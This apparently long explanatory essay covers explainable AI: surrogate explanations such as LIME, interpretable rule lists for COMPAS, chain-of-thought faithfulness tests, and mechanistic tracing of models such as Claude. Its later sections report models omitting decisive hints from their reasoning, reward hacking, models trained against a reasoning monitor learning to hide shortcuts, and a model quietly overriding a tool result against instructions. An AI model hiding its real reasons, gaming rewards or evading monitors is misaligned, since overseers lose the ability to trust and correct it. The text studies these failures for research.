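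Suppose a secret risk score depends only on age and equals (60 − age)² / 20 for anyone up to 60. We want to explain the score of a 30-year-old, using that person's data and two copies of it with the age changed to 20 and 40. If σ is 12 years, a copy ten years away gets a weight of about 0.5.

| Age | Secret score | Weight | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 45 | 1 | 47.5 |
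| 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 5 | not used | −12.5 |

The line that fits best is 47.5 − 3 × (age − 30), so the explanation is that each year of age takes off three points. This describes the score well near age 30 but very poorly at 50, where the line gives a negative score. As Babic and colleagues put it, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. If we repeat the exercise for a 50-year-old with copies aged 40 and 60, each year takes off only one point, so two defendants scored by the same rule would get different explanations of it.

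Even so, a rough local explanation can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues had a model that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. This was the same kind of shortcut as the hospital label on an X-ray, and the explanation didn't have to be perfect to reveal it.

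### What 90% agreement leaves unexplained

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates. For example, a developer might report that a surrogate agrees with the opaque model in 90% of cases.

Suppose an opaque model rates 100 of 1,000 defendants as high risk. A surrogate model that labels everyone low risk agrees with it 90% of the time, but disagrees on all 100 defendants rated high risk, who are the ones with reason to complain. A real surrogate would do better, but the percentage alone doesn't show which defendants it gets wrong.

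A surrogate model can also match another model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race, a surrogate that uses race could imitate the model fairly well. A defendant might then receive the explanation, "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black," which would be false because the original model does not use race.

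Rudin builds a general argument on this. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, we could use it to make the decisions and wouldn't need the original. If the match is imperfect, some of the explanations are wrong. With 90% agreement, a tenth are wrong, and the person reading one can't tell whether it is in that tenth. She concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

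Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted the first step of Rudin's argument, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful without being a complete description of the model. The second step supports a narrower conclusion than Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong", because a counterfactual explanation can be true even though it leaves out most of the model. Her argument does work against surrogates, because they describe a different model and can lead people to assume that the original works the same way.

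### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods also often contradict each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their rankings of the factors was below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. It argues that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods calculate different things. For the 30-year-old above, LIME gives a slope of three points a year, while the Shapley value for age would be 40 points if the baseline were a 50-year-old, and both numbers are correct. *GRANITE* (2026) traces other disagreements to how methods treat correlated or interacting factors.

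It is harder to excuse a single method that gives different explanations for the same case. LIME alters the data at random, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a small change in the sampling can produce a different explanation for the same patient. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as those of SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values. A lender could therefore rerun LIME until it got an explanation it liked. Researchers have also shown that a developer can build a biased model for which such methods produce innocent-looking explanations.

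Changing the model can affect an explanation as much as changing the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that the same method can give different explanations for models that make the same predictions. These differences may be accurate, since two models can reach the same output in different ways. This is a good reason not to infer what information COMPAS uses from a model that only predicts its scores.

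### Are surrogates insincere?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call these explanations "insincere-by-design". People ask for the reason that led to a decision, but a surrogate gives them one that could have led to it. Someone who relies on that reason may work on the wrong problem before reapplying, or blame the wrong thing. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work, Nicholson Price adds that people who compare their explanations may find that they were given different rules. The two defendants aged 30 and 50 would find this if they compared theirs.

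The word "insincere" describes the people who send out the explanation better than the software that generates it. A hospital that tells a patient, "This is roughly how the model behaves for people like you," is being candid even if the summary is rough. For this reason, Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends."

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates in "Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI" (2022). He calls the charge that they are mere rationalizations the "rationalization objection", and replies that scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. It still helps us understand why a heated sealed container can burst, because the molecules' size and attraction hardly matter there. A surrogate could likewise show the main pattern in an opaque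 model by ignoring the rest.

This is a good reply to the claim that a false model can't explain anything. But physicists know when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, while a defendant with a LIME printout doesn't know whether the line fits his case. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate how well its line fits near a given person, so a company could at least report that figure. Fleisher's defence also works better for an engineer studying a model's general behaviour than for someone like Loomis, whose case might be an exception.

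### Using the simple model instead

Rudin proposes using interpretable models, which people can follow directly, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The model is then its own explanation, so the reasons in the explanation are the ones that produced the decision. She calls it a myth that interpretable models are much less accurate when the data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by using interpretable models to find and fix mistakes in the data.

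For COMPAS, there is a direct comparison. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It counts the share of past cases a list gets wrong and adds a penalty for each rule, so an extra rule has to earn its place. It can also prove that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better on those cases. For Broward County, it produced three rules for predicting an arrest within two years:

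1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Lists of this kind were right on average for 66.5% of cases that weren't used to build them, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if clerks get 1% of those entries wrong, most forms will contain a mistake.

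Loomis, with his 12 arrests, would probably have come under the third rule and received the same unfavorable result. But he would have known why, and he could have shown whether a mistake on his form mattered. The list also makes it obvious that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, which is its most questionable feature. A court would have to decide whether that is acceptable, instead of guessing how the program uses sex. An interpretable model shows the reasons for its predictions, but those reasons may still be bad, and both models are wrong about a third of the time.

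Rudin proposes banning opaque models from some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. She expects resistance because a company can't easily charge for three rules that fit on a card. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS may be simple enough for people to follow if Northpointe published the model.

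Recent comparisons mostly support her on accuracy. Many of them use the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors, so people can see what each one contributed. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), it had an average AUC of 0.908 on 24 real datasets, against 0.909 for the best opaque model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found a similarly small gap in screening for heart disease, 0.843 against 0.844. An interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) did less well, matching a leading opaque method on some datasets and falling slightly behind on others.

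However, an explainable boosting machine can have thousands of parts, far more than a set of three rules. The more compact models in the first of these comparisons had AUCs 0.006 to 0.014 lower on average. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, also found that those designed to produce very small models take much longer to train. A large lender might care about differences of this size, but they seem worth accepting so that a defendant can see why a court considers him dangerous.

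The argument is much weaker for images and text. A judge already understands age and prior offences, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels, and no short list of rules about individual pixels will identify pneumonia. Babic and colleagues accept that interpretable models are preferable where developers can build them, but warn that an equally accurate simple model may not exist for some tasks.

Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by making a network compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples. A radiologist who saw that the network had matched the metal markers in the corners of two X-rays would know something was wrong. But the calculations that determine which parts count as similar would still be impossible to follow. Nobody has found a simple model that could replace a language model able to discuss almost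 any subject.

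## Language models that state their reasoning

A short list of rules can't do a language model's job, but a language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes models that routinely do this as models that "show their working". If the chain of thought accurately reports the reasons that produced a decision, someone refused a loan by such a model could read those reasons without a surrogate model or Shapley values.

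*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

This looks like a report of operative reasons partly because the model writes it before the answer. The model's earlier text is part of its input, so the "13" can affect the next step. Justin Fox's prompt about the humanities grants told ChatGPT to answer yes or no before explaining, so the explanations came too late to affect the answers. A chain of thought comes early enough, but that shows only that it could have produced the answer. The original question is also part of the input, and the answer may depend on something in it that is missing from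 the reasoning.

### The hint test

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and a branch manager has left a note in one file recommending refusal. The model refuses the loan, and its reasoning discusses only the applicant's debts. That reasoning doesn't show whether the note affected the decision, but the bank can test this by deleting the note and running the file again. If the model now approves the loan, the note was decisive and the reasoning left it out.

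Researchers do the same thing on a larger scale, usually with multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to compare:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. They pick out the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether its reasoning on those questions mentions relying on the hint.

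In an early experiment from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models' accuracy on later questions fell by as much as 36% because they often picked that letter when it was wrong. In their stated reasoning, they defended the wrong answers on the merits and didn't mention the pattern, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

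Models also change their answers by chance, and the test has to allow for this. Suppose each question has four options, and over 1,000 questions a model switches to the hinted option 300 times and to one of the other two 40 times. Nothing pointed to those two options, so chance seems to produce about 20 switches per option. About 20 of the 300 switches would probably have happened without the hint, which leaves about 280 that the hint caused. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 70 cases, the rate is 70 / 280, or 25%.

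Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic made this kind of correction in 2025, when they tested two models trained to write out their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer roughly 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so about 39% of the time.

Those models are now well out of date. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, report higher rates for two small open models from 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so 54.3% of the time, as judged by four larger language models.

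The same model can evidently get quite different results depending on the questions and hints, so these numbers don't establish steady progress from 25% to 89%. Barez and colleagues cite another study, by James Chua and Owain Evans, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen's. The 59% is still well above the 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. But even at 89.4%, about one in ten people whose decisions depended on something like the manager's note would get reasoning that left it out, and they couldn't tell from reading it.

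### Changing the written steps

Other tests keep the question the same and change the model's stated reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues removed steps from the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which a model explained why the square root of 144 is 12, and still answered 12 after the researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

This shows that the model didn't need the step, but the step may still have affected the original answer. A model can often reach an answer by several routes at once, and when researchers block one, another may take over, like the school board's second reason in *Mt. Healthy*.

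Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, instead introduced mistakes into a model's reasoning. They took questions the model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model then got the question wrong, they counted the inserted mistake as having affected the answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

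| Type of question | Model's normal accuracy | Error reached the answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school maths, the model nearly always continued as if nobody had changed the step. The three rows aren't perfectly comparable because the researchers changed numbers in the maths questions and words in the others. But when they changed numbers in arithmetic problems from the harder set, the error carried through to the answer 64.5% of the time.

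The best evidence against dismissing chains of thought altogether is that models may need them for hard tasks. A person can add two small numbers in their head but needs paper to multiply two six-digit ones, and what they write then affects the result. Similarly, a language model may not need written reasoning to refuse a loan to someone whose debts are 80% of their income, but may depend on it to work through 200 pages of a company's accounts.

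However, a model that ignores a mistake in its reasoning may still rely on the rest, just as an accountant can ignore a typing error in a column of figures and still use the other entries. When Jia and Mu tested a DeepSeek model trained to reason, fewer errors reached the answer, apparently because the model more often noticed and corrected them. Barez and colleagues add that altered steps may be unlike anything the model would write itself, which makes its reaction hard to interpret.

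A model can also depend on its written reasoning and still leave something important out of it. Chen and colleagues found that both models they tested mentioned hints less often on the harder of two question sets.

### Does the information pass through the reasoning?

Jia and colleagues try to measure faithfulness without designing a new hint or mistake for every task. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a direct route (P → A). They require three things:

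- The reasoning is sufficient, meaning that H(A | C) is low. This is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know the reasoning.
- The reasoning is complete, meaning that I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This is how much the prompt would tell us about the answer beyond what the reasoning already does.
- The reasoning is necessary, meaning that changing C changes A.

Suppose the bank's model writes "debts slightly above the limit, a borderline case" about 100 applicants. It refuses the 50 whose files contain a hostile note from the manager and approves the other 50. Someone who reads only the reasoning has a 50% chance of guessing a decision correctly, so H(A | C) is 1 bit. Someone who also sees the files can predict every decision, so I(P; A | C) is also 1 bit. Because both values are above zero, the reasoning is neither sufficient nor complete.

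To estimate the direct route in a real model, Jia and colleagues prevent the model from using the prompt when it writes the answer and measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. They can also block the reasoning to see how much the answer depends on it. Another method calculates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each part of the text. This method correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful than the DeepSeek model, whereas blocking the reasoning reversed the ranking.

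But reasoning can meet all three requirements and still leave out a cause of the decision. Suppose the manager's note leads the model to write a harsh assessment that ends "these debts are too high, so refuse". The reasoning is sufficient, because anyone who reads it can predict the refusal. It is complete in the technical sense, because the file adds nothing to that prediction. It is also necessary if a kinder assessment would have led to an approval. The note caused the refusal through the assessment, but the applicant would never learn about the note.

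Jia and Mu accept a similar limit, since their test covers only the step from the reasoning to the answer. Finding out what produced the reasoning takes a hint test or a look inside the model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside five small models and found that the written reasoning sometimes omitted internal concepts that had helped produce the answer.

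### Four conditions for faithfulness

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. They break this down into four conditions, which the table illustrates with examples from the bank's model.

| Condition | What it requires | How the reasoning could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each stated step affects the answer | It discusses the applicant's job, but reversing everything it says about the job changes nothing |
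| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | The note settles the answer, and the reasoning only defends it |
| Completeness | The reasoning discloses every critical cause | The debts and the note both count, but it mentions only the debts |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets proper standards, such as those of logic or law | It gives the debt ratio as 25% and concludes that this is above a limit of 45% |

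Completeness doesn't require the model to describe every internal calculation, which would be as useless to an applicant as SmartCredit's printout.

Soundness seems out of place in this list. If the loan officer had misread a debt ratio of 25% as 52% and given that figure as his reason, his account would be a faithful report of a bad decision. Barez and colleagues partly concede this, saying that soundness isn't strictly required because a model can reason incorrectly. Soundness matters for whether the decision was justified, which is a separate question from whether the account is faithful. An unsound step can still be a useful sign that the stated reasoning is unfaithful. Some models write that the third side of the triangle is 16 cm and then use the correct 13 cm without comment, so the correct number must not have come from the written calculation.

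Barez and colleagues also collected 1,000 papers about chains of thought from the year or so to June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. In 217 papers, the main method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model worked. Another 152 presented it to readers as an explanation but didn't build anything on it. The proportion that depended on it was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers), where the researchers checked the classifications by hand. The hint tests put the assumption behind the 217 papers in doubt, though the papers' conclusions may still be true.

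### Is this standard too strict?

Hint tests may make reasoning look worse than it is. Barez and colleagues mention an objection by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who distinguish false reasoning from merely incomplete reasoning. A model's calculation has so many parts that a few paragraphs have to leave most of them out.

That is a fair defence of leaving out minor influences, but the hint test includes only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Someone who learned about the hint would stop believing that the stated reasons determined the answer, just as CK would have stopped blaming her address if she had learned about the unpaid bill.

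A hint can also lead to sound reasoning. A student who hears that the answer to a maths problem is 12 may find a valid proof, which others can check without knowing about the hint. The bank's case is different because there is a respectable argument for refusing many of its applicants, and the manager's note determines which of them the model makes that argument about.

Others defend chains of thought as useful even when they are unfaithful. A model might diagnose a patient by matching the case to similar ones in its training data, but explain the diagnosis with textbook medicine. A doctor could still use the explanation to check the diagnosis. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from utility, meaning that an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. Barez and colleagues worry that people would trust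 a useful but unfaithful explanation too much, and that it would hide errors in the model's actual method, such as the X-ray models' reliance on hospital labels.

Barez and colleagues defend a higher standard for machines' explanations than for people's, even though people also give mistaken explanations of their choices. Günther and Kasirzadeh argued that programs are easier to inspect than brains, and Barez and colleagues add that inspecting programs is also more acceptable, legally and morally. They also argue that we can check people's accounts in critical jobs against documents and other evidence, while researchers often use chains of thought without any such check. Their last reason is that a developer can accidentally train a model to state reasoning that differs from its actual reasoning, while people don't normally receive such training.

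A chain of thought can help catch misconduct even if it is incomplete. If the bank's auditor finds "the manager wants this refused" in one, that is strong evidence that the note influenced the decision, while finding no mention of the note is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Developers monitor their models' chains of thought in the same way. This can reveal complicated plans, because a model may need to write them down to carry them out. But monitoring works only as long as the model has no incentive to leave out the incriminating sentence.

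### Penalising the written reasoning

Developers train language models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding good results. A model can sometimes get the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The model may discuss this openly in its chain of thought, or may describe an ordinary repair.

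*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. It gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise its models' reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest.

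But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to about 80. The 61% drop in wording would then greatly overstate the decline in open shortcuts, and the total would have risen.

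In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the wording stayed roughly level. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although the evidence is one comparison between small runs. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in 2025. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the misconduct.

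A model can avoid a penalty for discussing a shortcut by either giving up the shortcut or using it without mentioning it in its reasoning. The second option yields more reward because the shortcut itself is rewarded.

A bank with good intentions could easily make its model's stated reasons less reliable. Suppose it doesn't want the model to hold an applicant's neighbourhood against them, so it trains the model with a penalty whenever the reasoning mentions the neighbourhood. Letters based on this reasoning would soon cite only income and debts. The model might have stopped using the neighbourhood, or it might have learned to write about income and debts while still using it. Before the training, the reasoning could have revealed that the model was using the neighbourhood. Afterwards, the stated reasons would be poor evidence of the operative ones, because the bank had selected them for being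 acceptable.

Institutions put similar pressure on people. A government lawyer who tells officials which reasons will survive in court may improve their decisions, or only the memos that justify them. Barez and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the difference when they say that people don't normally receive this kind of training. But an official whose memo hides the real reasons usually knows it and may admit it under oath, while a model trained this way might have no such knowledge to disclose.

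The bank should instead test the decisions by changing the neighbourhood in each file and checking whether the result changes. It could then penalise the model for using the neighbourhood, whatever the reasoning said. But leaving the reasoning alone doesn't make it faithful. In Google's run, the model already left 11.2% of its shortcuts out of its reasoning at the start. Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded only for their answers learned to exploit flaws in the grading and rarely mentioned this in their reasoning.

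### Training for more faithful reasoning

The protection that comes from hard tasks may also weaken as models improve, because a later model may not need written reasoning to assess a loan file that requires it today. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improve models' ability to solve problems without writing, while later training can improve their control over what they write. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect indicators, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

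Design changes could have the same effect more directly. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it do some reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

Some researchers are trying to train models to report their reasoning more accurately. Jia and colleagues weakened the direct route from prompt to answer during training, and the models then revealed more of their shortcuts in their reasoning. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves agree with their behaviour. A developer can change either one to fit the other, but only a corrected description would help someone the bank has already refused because of a manager's note.

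Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, test a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, whether or not the reasoning is acceptable. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. Unlike Google's accidental penalty, this reward gives a model no reason to avoid mentioning a shortcut. But a clear argument for a refusal is also informative about the refusal, so the bank would still need to delete the manager's note and run the file again to check whether the note affected the decision.

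## How a language model added 36 and 59

Deleting a note from a loan file and running the file again tests a single influence that somebody already suspects. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look inside a neural network for the parts that compute its output. In one of their best-known cases, a language model correctly added 36 and 59, then described a method it hadn't used.

### Two paths to 95

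Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a different method inside the model. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a total near 92. Another path handled only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. In simplified terms, the model then chose the number nearest 92 that ends in 5, which is 95. This works if the estimate is less than five away from the right answer. An estimate of 89 would have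 led to 85.

The same parts of the model were active when the researchers traced the answer within the longer conversation, so the request for an explanation hadn't made the model switch to the school method. They suggest that the mismatch arose because, in training, the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations but learned to add by a separate process that nobody designed. Nisbett and Wilson thought people did something similar when they explained their choices with everyday theories.

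The model's reply justifies its answer well, because anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is correct. It is also a post-hoc rationale that doesn't describe how the model produced the answer.

### Tracing the paths

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by training a replacement model to imitate parts of the original. Its components, called features, tend to respond to more specific things, and only a few are active at a time. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

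The researchers usually label a feature by reading texts that activate it. For addition they could be more thorough, so they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots exposed mistakes in their earlier labels. For example, they had thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, but it actually detected a 6 and a 9.

They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones:

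A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active feature s is, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt. If s has an activity of 2 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, s contributes 1 to t. Tracing these contributions back from "95" and dropping the minor ones produces a diagram of the computation, called an attribution graph.

The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. The researchers therefore test the graph on the original model by reversing the activity of particular features and observing the effect.

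| What the researchers suppressed | Effect on the original model |
|---|---|
| The 6 at the end of 36 | It answered 98 |
| The 9 at the end of 59 | It answered 91 |
| The table entry for 6 + 9 | Its answers spread over a range of about five |
| The rough sizes of 36 and 59 | The size path weakened, and the last-digit path was largely unaffected |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 98 is consistent with adding 9 to itself, which gives a number ending in 8, but by the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12. The researchers' ability to disrupt either path while leaving the other mostly intact is stronger evidence.

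The entry for 6 + 9 also turned up in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Most attempts at tracing are less successful. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. On prompts that excluded easy cases, the best replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. Researchers can add corrections to make the two match on a given prompt, but they can't interpret the corrections.

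The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on some earlier words rather than others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it picked B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had determined that 1945 was correct. A graph of a loan refusal could have the same gap at the most important step.

### Putting internal states into words

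Attribution graphs take experts hours to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to produce something anyone could read. A model's internal state at a given moment is a long list of numbers, h. They train one copy of the model to describe h in English and another to turn the description back into numbers, ĥ. The score for the whole system is:

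1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The top of the fraction measures the error in the rebuilt states. The bottom is the error from ignoring the descriptions and always guessing the average state, h̄. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers also used the method on another arithmetic problem, for which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then gone back to that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. The model's answer was right, but a user would have wrongly assumed that it came from the tool.

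The descriptions also contain made-up details, such as quotations that aren't in the text the model was reading. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says the company's researchers read the descriptions for themes and look for independent confirmation.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the internal state, but not that it correctly explains what the state does. A number plate similarly identifies a car without describing its engine.

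Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some causal evidence. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of its internal state to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the edit back into numbers, and added these to the state. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but point out that the edit would have had the same effect if the state held only a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

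Another approach trains a language model to answer questions about a second model's internal states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) develops a general-purpose version. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a later test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

### Models' reports about themselves

It would be simpler if a model could describe its own workings correctly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for this:

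- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This dependence is internal, meaning that the model isn't just inferring its state from what it has already written.
- The model registers the state as its own, instead of simply blurting out a word that the state makes likely.

Claude's account of carrying the one fails the first condition. A report can also meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it learned the phrase in training.

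Lindsey tested the conditions by planting the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, in a model's activity and asking whether the model noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses the worry that planting a pattern might cause a correct report by a route that bypasses the state being reported. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports finding internal components that affect whether a model reports a disturbance in its processing and where it locates the disturbance.

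A bank would care more about whether its model can accurately report how heavily it weighs income and debts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights. The models' reports of these weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices, and training on examples of accurate reports raised this to about 0.75. That is close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes. But the models may have learned which weights they generally use without observing any particular decision. A bank's model could then correctly report that it usually gives most weight to debts, but wrongly cite debts as the reason for refusing an applicant when the actual cause was a manager's note.

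A model can make good decisions without reporting on them faithfully. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) finds that, during training, faithful reports lag far behind a model's performance on the decisions, then emerge suddenly.

### The mechanism as only a cause

Claude answered 95 because of an estimate and a table of last digits. Even a complete and accurate trace of this process leaves open the philosophical question of whether these causes were also Claude's reasons.

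Suppose a neuroscientist recorded the activity of every nerve cell in a woman as she added 36 and 59. The recording would help explain why she said "95", but she would give as her reason that she had worked out the sum, not that her nerve cells had fired. If Claude's features are like her nerve cells, the trace is only a causal explanation. This fits the common view that acting for a reason requires attitudes such as beliefs and desires.

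The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two paths the researchers described make up a method that people can use and report, not a pattern of firing cells. The method is to estimate the total, work out the last digit and choose a number that fits both. If the woman had used it and told us she had carried the one, we would say she was wrong about her method, not that she had left out what her brain cells did. So Claude's reply is false even if the model has no reasons at all.

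Suppose researchers trace Lucie's low SmartCredit score to a feature that responds to fans of French film, and suppressing that feature would have got her the mortgage. If the feature is only a cause of the refusal, the bank can truthfully deny that anyone refused her for her taste in films. An American bank would still have to disclose the feature under Regulation B if it was a principal factor.

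### Parts of a network as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) argue that a network's internal parts can count as epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something. On their account, a neuron can be a reason to believe that an image shows a 3, and it can also support or oppose other beliefs.

Their method starts with a set of cases, such as 1,024 labelled images, and records the neuron's activity in each. It then multiplies each case's probability by e (about 2.72) raised to the power of that activity, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Cases in which the neuron is more active therefore become more probable. The neuron's strength as a reason for a claim is:

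strength = ½ × log(posterior odds / prior odds)

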